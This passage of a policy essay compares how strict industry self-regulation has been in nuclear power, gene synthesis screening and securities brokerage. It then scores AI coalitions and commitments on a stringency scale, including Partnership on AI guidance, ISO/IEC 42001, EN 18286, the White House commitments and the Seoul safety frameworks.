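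Slower committees may also write better standards. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe analysed consensus as a war of attrition in which the side with the better proposal can hold out longer. This delay helps to select good proposals, although choosing one at random immediately is sometimes better. They found that a neutral party who can break deadlocks can improve on both methods, even without knowing which proposal is best.

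The same archive contains some evidence that committees diluted or abandoned their work. Simcoe's estimates cover only delay, however, so they don't show whether commercial committees did this more than others.

| Outcome | Trace in the internet archive | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The average standard took 774 days, and the average unendorsed document 595 | Standards may be harder to write |
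| Dilution | Authors revised one draft 48 times as a standard, then the committee published it without endorsement | The idea may not have been ready |
| Silence | 933 drafts expired, and 25 committees published nothing | Some drafts were poor, or their authors lost interest |

Researchers could also use the task force's drafts to measure dilution. Each requirement uses a word with a fixed meaning, such as "must", "should" or "may", so anyone can count how many times "must" became "should" between the first draft and the last. Researchers could do the same count for an AI coalition if it published its drafts.

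### What narrow standards bodies ask of their members

Standards bodies also set rules for their own members, and these rules show how much a group is willing to demand. Chiao and colleagues tested whether bodies friendly to technology owners demand less of those owners. They measured friendliness partly by who belonged to each body.

Economists scored the friendliness of 59 standards bodies, giving each a point for being a special interest group, having only companies as members, approving standards by simple majority, and having been founded after 1995. Special interest groups are often small, admit members by invitation and can agree quickly. A second score measured the concessions each body asked for, which were promises to license patents free of charge or on reasonable terms, and to accept the body's decision in disputes. The correlation between the two scores was −0.53, so friendlier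 bodies tended to ask for clearly less. When the four features were examined separately, only being a special interest group and having only companies as members were consistently related to weaker demands.

In this sample, bodies with narrow membership tended to have weaker obligations. A free licence resembles a safety rule because the member bears the cost and outsiders receive much of the benefit. A small club of companies that own the technology has little reason to accept that cost, however well its members get on. This supports the self-protection explanation for weak standards, but it is only a correlation, and the strictest group was very small because just 9% of the bodies required free licences.

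About 63% of the bodies compromised by requiring members to license patents on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, typically without defining either adjective. Companies that disagree about price can all accept this wording, so it is a good example of dilution.

Loose drafting can also leave a rule hard to enforce. The chip designer Rambus belonged to a standards body for computer memory in the 1990s and did not disclose a patent application covering technology the group was discussing. When Rambus later sued manufacturers, they accused it of fraud, and a trial court agreed. In 2003 an appeals court read the body's disclosure rule narrowly and found that Rambus had not broken it. Chiao and colleagues thought the company had plainly violated the spirit of the rule.

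### From compatible equipment to safety rules

Simcoe thought his findings could apply to certification programmes and codes of conduct, but he warned, with good reason, that conflict might show up there in other ways, such as poor compliance or competing standards.

Companies that need compatible equipment all lose while they argue over a standard. Microsoft and AOL might each prefer their own messaging format, but either could gain from a common one. With a safety rule, a company whose compliance costs would exceed its gains saves money every month the rule is delayed. It can keep arguing until the others give up, so a dispute that would only delay an internet standard may prevent a safety committee from adopting any rule.

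A compatibility standard also largely enforces itself, since a device that ignores it won't work with other devices. But a company can sign a safety rule and ignore it without its product failing. Reluctant members therefore have less reason to fight over the wording of a safety rule, particularly if nobody will check compliance. So a safety committee might finish sooner than an internet committee, and its speed wouldn't show that its members had agreed to anything demanding.

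Safety rules are also easier to water down than message formats. Two incompatible formats have no useful midpoint, so a committee usually has to choose one. A coalition that can't agree between a 30-day test and no test can settle on ten days, or on "adequate time". Such compromises avoid delay by making the rule less strict, so the length of negotiations is a poor measure of how much conflict has damaged a safety rule. Researchers would do better to compare drafts.

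Some AI safety work resembles setting compatibility standards. Developers would all benefit from a common format for incident reports or a shared way of scoring dangerous capabilities, but each would save money if the others adopted the one it already uses. Simcoe's results apply fairly directly to such cases and suggest that close competitors will agree slowly. A neutral chair with the power to choose the standard might help. A chair would help less with a rule on delaying releases, because a company that objects to any delay can leave the coalition when the chair decides against it.

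## Other hazardous industries that regulated themselves

A company can leave most industry coalitions if it dislikes their rules. But an American nuclear operator would risk losing its insurance if it left the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which operators inspect one another's plants, and a brokerage firm that leaves FINRA generally has to close. Makers of synthetic DNA faced no such penalty in 2009, when five of the largest wrote their own screening rules instead of signing an existing code. INPO and FINRA have far stronger powers of inspection and punishment than the DNA companies gave their group, even though FINRA's members are much more varied.

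### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) treats the result as a surprising success for self-regulation.

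The book's title echoes a speech by Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, who told his peers that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak (2012) explained why in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*. The country could do without nuclear power because utilities can generate electricity in other ways, so one more accident might have closed every plant. Federal law also required the owners of all other reactors to help pay if an accident at one reactor caused more damage than its owner's insurance covered. The blogger Jack Devanney argued that the utilities realized only after Three Mile Island that this law had made them one another's insurers.

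The nuclear utilities had shared this exposure before the accident and had done little about it. Officials told Rees that each utility used to behave like an "island unto itself", according to *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The utilities also used many different reactor designs. They adopted strict rules only after the accident had made their shared exposure obvious.

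By about 2010 INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant and another week or two on the report. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it avoided the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors.

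Every plant received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and showed them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One executive called this "management by embarrassment", according to Rees's book, which Taylor and Wolak quoted.

Outsiders never saw the grades. INPO at first sent its written reports to the whole industry, but Rees noticed that the inspectors were softening their language because chief executives feared the consequences of blunt reports. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its head later said discussions had become more candid. The secrecy means the public has to trust INPO's account of its own strictness. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised some inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an industry-funded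 body can be impartial.

Utilities faced financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, charges lower premiums to the plants with the best INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would arrange equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would quickly discuss ending its coverage. As of 2011, no utility had tried to leave. INPO also reports serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant.

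INPO needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in its best-known case. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and stern letters, and its president met the company's chief executive, but the company's responses did not satisfy INPO. The commission eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry figures chosen by INPO condemned the company's plan for reopening it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure alone had failed for more than two years, but it worked once the company needed the government's permission to reopen.

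The inspection rule scores about 9 on the ten-point stringency scale. It requires a visible, expensive act on a fixed schedule, and the plant's owner doesn't choose the inspectors. It loses a point because INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant itself.

Taylor and Wolak reported that the risk of an unplanned outage at each American nuclear plant had been falling since the plant opened, and that it fell faster after Three Mile Island. They credited INPO with much of the improvement, but also cited changes in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's oversight, utility mergers that spread the better operators' methods, and new pricing schemes that rewarded owners for keeping their plants running. Nobody has cleanly separated INPO's contribution from the others.

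### The dispute over screening DNA orders

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from genetic sequences that customers submit, then ship it by express mail. Scientists had used synthetic DNA to recreate poliovirus by 2002 and the 1918 influenza virus by 2005, and a terrorist might try to order pieces of a dangerous virus. Some companies therefore began comparing orders with databases of known pathogens. At Blue Heron Biotechnology, in Washington State, software flagged close matches and an expert then checked the customer and the purpose of the order. In July 2009, a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes haemorrhagic fever. Blue Heron concluded that the order was probably for vaccine work and filled it.

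*Double-Edged DNA* (Jonathan Tucker, Issues in Science and Technology, 2010) describes the industry's attempts to agree on a standard. Seven firms formed a consortium in 2006, but it relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive. In 2007 five German companies formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) and began drafting a code that required human review of flagged orders. In mid-2009 DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany proposed a cheaper system, in which software would compare orders with a frequently updated list of dangerous sequences and no expert would look at the matches.

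DNA2.0 and GENEART, the two largest suppliers in the industry, made the weaker proposal. They sold the same product and had well-known names to protect, so this counts against the idea that very small groups of large, similar firms write stricter rules. One possible explanation is that a highly automated firm with low prices gains more by removing the one step that needs a biologist. In that case, the cost of complying mattered more than exposure did.

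Other companies objected that the automated system was less capable than what firms were already doing, and by September its supporters had backed down. Stephen Maurer, a Berkeley lawyer who helped with the German code, had warned of "a race to the bottom" in a *Nature* article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, but that didn't happen in 2009. The IASB finished its code in November, and two weeks later DNA2.0, GENEART, Blue Heron and two others announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) with a protocol of their own. The five firms had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to the consortium's announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

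The protocol was no weaker than the German code in any important respect. Members had to screen every order in full and have an expert examine any match with a pathogen. They had to refuse orders for a complete virus or working toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents, report suspicious customers to the police or the FBI, and keep records for eight years. The main difference was who wrote the rules. The Germans had let any interested company take part, while the IGSC's founders had met in secret and gave only members a say in later changes. Blue Heron and GENEART had refused to sign the German code because it left technical decisions to an expert group that didn't answer to the companies.

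The five large firms' rule was strict, but much of it described what they already did. *Gene-makers put forward security standards* (Lok, 2009) reports that GENEART and Blue Heron both said their existing practices differed little from the German code. GENEART had thus proposed an industry standard weaker than its own practice. The open process did produce vagueness where practice was unsettled. Companies at the German group's workshop disagreed about whether screeners should work out what a suspicious gene does, and the code let each company decide.

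The IGSC protocol scores about 5 on the stringency scale. It requires specific acts for every order, but these added little to what the founders were already doing, and its checks are weak. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) noted that a company must demonstrate its screening when it joins, but that no later test is required. The German group had planned yearly certification and was considering sending its members fake orders for dangerous sequences to see whether they noticed.

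Tucker thought companies had little reason to cheat because screening was cheap and large customers wanted it. The drug company AstraZeneca already refused to buy from suppliers that didn't screen. He contrasted screening with greenhouse gas emissions, where each firm gains by polluting while the others cut back. His argument is plausible for the software but less so for the human review, which the two largest suppliers probably wouldn't have proposed to drop if it had cost almost nothing.

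### FINRA and compulsory membership

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit, funded by its members, that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. In 1938, Congress allowed brokers to form such associations under government supervision. The largest, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), began work the following year. In 2007, it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

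For decades a brokerage firm could stay out of the NASD and let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervise it directly. Congress ended that choice in 1983. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public must now belong to FINRA, so a firm that loses its membership generally can't stay in that business.

FINRA examines firms' records and can fine, suspend or expel them. One of its rules requires firms to report certain events, such as findings that they broke securities law, within 30 days. A comparable rule for AI incidents would score about 9 on the stringency scale, with 1 point for cost and 2 for each of the other criteria.

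More than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA. Some have a few employees and others are arms of the largest banks in the world, so their exposure and compliance costs vary enormously. A varied membership is not enough to make rules weak, or FINRA's would be very weak. No FINRA member has a veto. The SEC must approve most new rules and can change them itself, and public representatives outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. In terms of the seven-firm model, a firm that rejects the standard loses everything, so it will accept almost any standard that leaves it in business.

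The SEC also reviews FINRA's punishments. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the case, reasoning that a private body probably couldn't hold such power unsupervised. FINRA's most severe penalty therefore depends on the government in two ways. The law puts an expelled firm out of business, and a public agency has to be able to overrule the expulsion.

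Compulsory membership and government oversight did not prevent the NASD from favouring its members. In 1994 two outside economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted certain prices, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and cost investors money. The SEC corrected the problem only after this discovery. It concluded in 1996 that the dealers had too much influence over the NASD, which had failed to enforce its rules against them. The NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

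### Acting just enough to forestall a law

Firms may also regulate themselves to prevent a law from being passed. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, the public has to spend time and money to campaign for a law, and an industry can make the campaign not worthwhile by taking some precautions first.

Suppose each unit of precaution is worth 3 to the public, and a campaign costing 12 would win a law requiring 10 units. If the industry does nothing, the public campaigns, spending 12 to gain 30. If the industry already takes 6 units, the law would add only 4, worth 12, so the public would gain nothing by campaigning. The industry therefore stops at 6 and avoids the cost of the other 4.

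The public isn't worse off in this example. It would have gained 30 − 12 = 18 from the law, and it gains 6 × 3 = 18 from the voluntary precautions. Maxwell and his colleagues identified conditions under which self-regulation leaves both sides better off once the expense of political conflict is included. They also found that manufacturers cut toxic releases faster in US states where more people belonged to conservation groups. They used membership to measure the threat of regulation, though those states may differ in other ways that affect pollution.

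The amount of precaution an industry must take depends on the threat of a law. If a disaster angers people and the cost of campaigning falls from 12 to 3, the industry must take 9 units of precaution to prevent a law. If people lose interest and the cost rises to 24, 2 units are enough. The oil industry behaved much like this after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989. It promised large sums for research on cleaning up spills, but *Changing Business as Usual* found that the industry soon forgot those commitments "as memories dimmed".

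The model assumes that the public can see how much the industry is doing. If it can't, a code that only appears to deliver 6 units may prevent the law just as well. This may help explain how Responsible Care calmed investors while its members' pollution fell no faster than other firms'. Preventing a law is also a collective good, so a large industry may fail to prevent a law that a small one could.

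The theory fits the history of coal ash better than that of nuclear power. Electric utilities opposed rules on the toxic ash from their power stations and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency refrained from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also runs nuclear plants that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects, so its ash and its reactors were under very different regimes. INPO didn't forestall government regulation, because the government tightened its own supervision of reactors at the same time.

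In gene synthesis, the government's proposal was weaker than the industry's. An advisory board had recommended compulsory screening in 2006, but officials chose voluntary guidelines, partly because they feared putting American suppliers at a disadvantage. Their draft of November 27, 2009, relied on software that flagged an order only if it resembled a listed agent more closely than anything else. The SARS virus, which wasn't on the list, would have passed. Critics warned that firms wanting cheap screening would adopt this method and that others would have to follow. Tucker expected the government to strengthen the draft, but the final version in 2010 kept the same method. Fear of a stricter law therefore can't easily explain why the companies went further than the guidelines. The weak guidelines did remove a reason to go further still, and the companies largely stopped working on new standards.

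### Which features did the work

The table compares the three bodies on the features that might explain how strict they were.

| Feature | INPO | IGSC | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 utilities by about 2010, more at first | Five large firms at first | More than 3,000 firms of all sizes |
| Exposure | Similar, since one accident could close every plant | Probably similar | Very varied |
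| Recent disaster | Three Mile Island | None with synthetic DNA | The 1929 crash, nine years before the law |
| Checking | Inspection every two years | A demonstration on joining | Examinations with access to records |
| Sanctions | Peer pressure, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Weak | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business |
| Role of the state | Licenses plants and can close them | Voluntary guidance | Compels membership and reviews decisions |

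Similar exposure probably helped INPO, because a utility's chief executive had good reason to care about a distant, badly run plant. Utilities also seldom competed for customers, and public agencies controlled their prices, so they gained little by being less careful than other utilities. AI developers compete directly, so they would find it harder to co-operate in this way. But FINRA enforces strict rules even though its members lack similar exposure, and the nuclear utilities had similar exposure for years before they formed INPO.

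Having few firms in an industry explains less about whether self-regulation works. The United States still had 45 nuclear operators in 1995, several years after INPO showed its power at Peach Bottom. Only two companies made the cheaper proposal for DNA screening. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme that let a small group of large investment banks assess their own risks. It ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market.

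A disaster can start reform, but it doesn't determine what standards firms write. Three Mile Island led to compulsory inspections within a few years, while Bhopal led to Responsible Care, which had no compulsory inspections until 2002. The chemical companies also had no regulator or common insurer that cared whether they belonged to the program.

Insurance appears in only one of the three histories, so its separate effect is hard to judge. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed insurance rates among several ways it held members to account, along with grades and peer pressure. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, pointed out that competing insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers. The nuclear utilities' mutual insurer had less reason to do so because its customers were also its owners and would pay for one another's accidents. Trout, who works for a company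 that insures AI, wanted a similar insurer for a few large AI developers but thought one was unlikely to form unless government required developers to insure against catastrophes.

State backing is the strongest explanation for why the two strict bodies were strict, since both had it. Offshore drilling provides a useful comparison because many of the same companies operated in both US and European waters. *Changing Business as Usual* reported that from 2004 to 2009, offshore oil and gas workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in US waters as in European ones. Britain had long required operators to show that they had a complete system for managing safety, while the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, had resisted such a requirement in the United States. Differences in weather, equipment or contractors might explain part of the gap, but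 differences in how much the companies stood to lose from an accident are unlikely to explain most of it.

The Petroleum Institute also provides some of the best support for the hypothesis that mixed membership weakens standards. Its members ranged from global oil companies to small independent drillers, and it worked by consensus. One industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily meet. The commission put more blame on the institute's role as the industry's chief lobbyist. Because the institute had a mixed membership and also lobbied, its record can't show which did more to weaken its standards.

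These cases suggest that differences among members weaken rules mainly when a reluctant firm can veto a rule or leave without much loss. The DNA companies could leave, but government power made leaving costly for the brokers, and licensing and insurance together made it costly for the nuclear operators. Government power doesn't guarantee strict rules, as the Nasdaq dealers showed.

FINRA shows that a varied membership doesn't always produce weak rules, and the proposal from DNA2.0 and GENEART shows that a small group of large firms doesn't always want strict ones. But three chosen cases can't show how common such exceptions are, or how much stricter rules become when a regulator backs them. INPO and FINRA are also famous because they lasted and acquired real power, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens when an industry tries to regulate itself. A fair sample would include attempts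 that faded away, like the DNA companies' first consortium, but these leave few records.

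## What broad AI coalitions have codified

Broad AI coalitions have written long lists of good practices but made few of them compulsory. They tell developers to assess risks, test models and keep records, and usually let each developer decide how much is enough. Governments have also collected safety pledges from mixed groups of companies. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most demanding of these texts. Its signatories include companies as different as OpenAI and IBM, so a varied membership doesn't rule out a strict text.

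### Ambitious advice that binds nobody

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, universities, media organisations and campaign groups. In October 2023 it released guidance for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. It listed Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and research institutes among the organisations it had consulted, and called the guidance "guidelines for voluntary action" (Partnership on AI, 2023).

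Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) sets extensive expectations for developers. In the edition for frontier models that stay on the developer's servers, the "baseline" includes giving outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to test a model before release. Under the guidance, developers should also consult independent auditors and try the model in limited settings first. They should write down their plans for training data and safety tests before research on a model begins.

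But the interactive version of Partnership on AI's guidance, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, defines the baseline as "Suggested minimum practices to meet the guidance". Nobody checks whether a company follows them or penalises one that doesn't. A written safety case, which explains why a model is safe enough to develop, is only a further recommendation. The guidance scores about 4 on the ten-point stringency scale. It names the kinds of action to take and requires some extra work, but lets each developer judge whether its model counts as frontier and choose its outside testers.

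The strictest advice also applied to hardly any models when the guidance appeared. It was for models that significantly improved on the state of the art, and the interactive version listed GPT-4, Claude and Llama as examples of the next category down. A developer could support the strictest advice without changing how it released its current products.

The Partnership on AI's guidance recommends that developers start with restricted access to a frontier model before they consider releasing the weights. In the bargaining model, an open-weight developer would veto a rule like that, but Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta and was vice-chair of the Partnership's board, praised the guidance. Meta may have had little reason to resist because the guidance was not binding and did not yet apply to Llama.

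Partnership on AI's mixed membership probably made its guidance longer. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) has 22 guidelines, which cover AI help with biological weapons as well as the treatment of data workers, environmental harm and effects on jobs. Each kind of member could add its own concern because members didn't have to act on one another's concerns.

### One standard for every organisation

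ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI, has firmer wording. The identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), states that an organisation "shall" adopt an AI policy, assess its risks and how its systems could affect individuals and society, and audit itself.

The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so a hospital with a chatbot can seek the same certificate as OpenAI. To fit both, it prescribes procedures but lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk. An annex lists safeguards, but an organisation may omit any it considers unnecessary if it records why.

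Suppose two developers each estimate a 2% chance that a new model would help a novice build a weapon. One has set its limit at 1% and holds the model back, while the other has set its limit at 5% and releases it. Both could conform to the standard if they followed and documented their own procedures.

The standard scores about 5, one point for each feature. The organisation decides how to carry out the required acts, when to repeat them and which certifier to hire. Certification is voluntary, and the worst penalty is losing the certificate.

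All this resembles Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code. A varied membership may be one reason for the resemblance, but ISO's standards for managing quality, security and privacy have the same basic structure. The AI committee used a template that predates any disagreement among AI companies.

### Standards for the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools used by employers, and leaves the details to technical standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write those standards. A company that follows a standard the Commission has accepted is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The request covered high-risk uses, not frontier models as such.

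The two bodies gave the work to a joint committee. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) puts the number of contributing experts at more than 1,000. About 200 people registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched online and found 143 people who said they were involved. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Academics and think tanks accounted for 16% and civil society for 9%.

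This sample overrepresents people who advertise their work on LinkedIn, and the group that collected it was campaigning against corporate influence. But the Commission also acknowledged that industry had a majority. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reported that academics and civil society could join but took little part, often because they lacked money or didn't know about the work.

The committee may be less varied than it looks. One anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that drafting often began with an empty page, so companies that already had an internal policy could set the starting point. If so, a standard may reflect what the best-prepared company already does rather than what the most reluctant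 one will accept. That would be self-protection by large firms, which doesn't require a varied membership.

The standards were also very late. In October 2025 the two bodies asked a small group of experts already on the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip its final vote if an earlier consultation went well (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The first finished standard, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in July 2026, more than three years after the original request. It took legal effect on October 14 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

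Commercial conflict may have contributed to the delay, as it did on internet committees, but other causes are at least as plausible. The Commission first requested the standards before the Act was final. The committee also had to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements, while earlier European standards of this type had dealt with product safety. The delay benefited companies that disliked the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready.

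Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 supports a law, the AI Act. The consumer group ANEC, which helped to write the standard, described it in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* as translating the law into "practical processes which can be verified". The standard and the Act together score about 7. Four of those points come from the Act, because providers must comply before they sell a high-risk system and can be fined for breaches. Outside checking scores only 1 because most providers can check their own compliance.

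The European Commission had seven officials on the committee as observers. They explained the law and reviewed drafts, but the Commission told the EU's ombudsman that they took no part in the drafting. The Commission's main power is to refuse to recognise a finished standard that doesn't meet the Act's requirements.

### A technical foundation with 305 members

The Agentic AI Foundation began in December 2025 around several technical projects for AI agents. One was the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic had created as a common method for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The foundation reported having 305 members by October 22, 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Members that had joined in the previous quarter included Ant Group, Royal Bank of Canada, the Gates Foundation and the US government's standards institute, NIST.

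The foundation's director, Mazin Gilbert, said that members were asking how agents authenticate, how to verify their actions and who is accountable for them. These are safety questions, but raising them is only a statement of aims, which scores 0 on the stringency scale. The foundation exists mainly to make products work together, so it would be unfair to call this a failed attempt at strict rules. Companies can join to influence a protocol they use without accepting any limit on the models they build.

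When Anthropic released the protocol in 2024, the specification said that a human "should" always be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool, but it used "must" for many technical requirements. A mixed coalition can't have caused the weaker wording, since Anthropic alone chose it a year before the foundation existed.

### Common, optional and missing practices

| Text | Specific act | Trigger | Cost | Outside checking | Consequence | Total |
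|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI guidance for frontier models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| EN 18286, with the AI Act | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Agentic AI Foundation's stated aims | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three texts call for risk management and written procedures. Almost any company can adopt these at modest cost, and companies can agree on them without agreeing about how dangerous AI is.

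Practices that could stop or delay a product tend to be optional. The Partnership on AI's baseline includes outside testing, but the baseline is only a suggestion. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation decide which safeguards it needs.

None of the texts provides for a fixed waiting period before release, a coalition-appointed assessor, or a shared limit on dangerous capabilities. The coalitions themselves can't fine anyone.

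This pattern is close to what the bargaining model predicts for mixed groups, but the self-protection explanation predicts the same gaps, because the missing rules would mostly burden frontier developers. The bargaining model also suggested that application builders would vote for strict rules on frontier training. The Partnership on AI's longest list of advice is for frontier models, which is consistent with that, but its members weren't voting on binding rules.

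### The White House commitments as more companies joined

In July 2023 seven companies made eight safety commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024. (The accord that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is separate.)

The eight commitments stayed essentially the same each time more companies signed, although the breadth-depth trade-off would suggest a weaker text, and their scope arguably widened. The first version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which would have exempted most of the newcomers. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. However, the newcomers signed an existing text, so this case is weak evidence of what 15 or 16 companies would have negotiated from the start.

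The commitments score about 4. Companies promised to have independent experts test major releases and to publish reports on what their models could do. But they faced no penalty for breaking a promise, and some promises, such as "protecting children", were too vague to check.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple.

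The table gives the average for each commitment. The figures for the two groups are calculated from the study's scores for individual companies.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | Ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 43% |
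| Sharing information | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 44% | 0% or 10% |

The last row has two values because the study gives Palantir 0% in one place and 100% in another.

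The highest and lowest averages are both misleading. Half the companies made no audio or image models and so passed the first commitment automatically. The rest averaged 84%. Weight security scored worst, even though the bargaining model implies that companies would protect their model weights for their own benefit. Companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret, and undisclosed measures earned no points. Some signatories also had hardly any models to protect.

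Earlier signatories scored higher. The first seven averaged 69%, the next eight 45%, and Apple 13%. What the companies do probably explains this better than when they signed. Six of the first seven are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The seventh, Inflection, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 and had largely stopped competing at the frontier. It scored 37%, below the average for the second group.

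Company size doesn't explain the gap either. Among the ten companies outside the Forum, the five largest by revenue (Apple, IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce and Adobe) averaged 41%, as did the five smaller ones (Cohere, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI). Apple had ample money to comply, although it had less than six months to do so before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

That leaves at least two explanations. Frontier developers may have tried harder because they had more at stake, or the commitments may have suited their business better. A company that trains few models has little to red-team and few flaws for outsiders to find. The gap between the groups was widest for red-teaming and for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. One of the 30 indicators also gave credit largely for belonging to the Forum, but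 this accounts for only about three points of the 34-point gap. The researchers recommended that future commitments give different duties to companies in different parts of the supply chain.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The commitments from the May 2024 summit in Seoul were more precise. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to state which risks it would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the company's thresholds.

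The promise to publish a framework scores about 6, because anyone can see whether the framework exists and the deadline was a fixed event. It loses points because each company reports on itself and a company that misses the deadline faces no consequences. The promise to stop could cost companies more than any other promise in these texts, but each company sets its own thresholds, just as each organisation does under ISO/IEC 42001.

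Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four joined later. In 2025, 12 of the 20 had frameworks:

- **Published:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- **Not published:** 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

All six Forum members published a framework, compared with six of the other 14 signatories. Ten of the original 16 signatories and two of the four that joined later published one, but these numbers are too small to show that the later signatories were less committed. Company size again explains little, since IBM and Samsung did not publish a framework and Magic, a small start-up, did. Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu did not publish one either. Inflection had mostly left frontier development, but Mistral and Zhipu were still training large models.

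Publication is also a low bar, since a few pages of general intentions would meet it as well as a detailed plan would.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act places legal duties on developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties for the most capable models. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Thirteen independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office led the drafting, and about 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners took part in the consultation.

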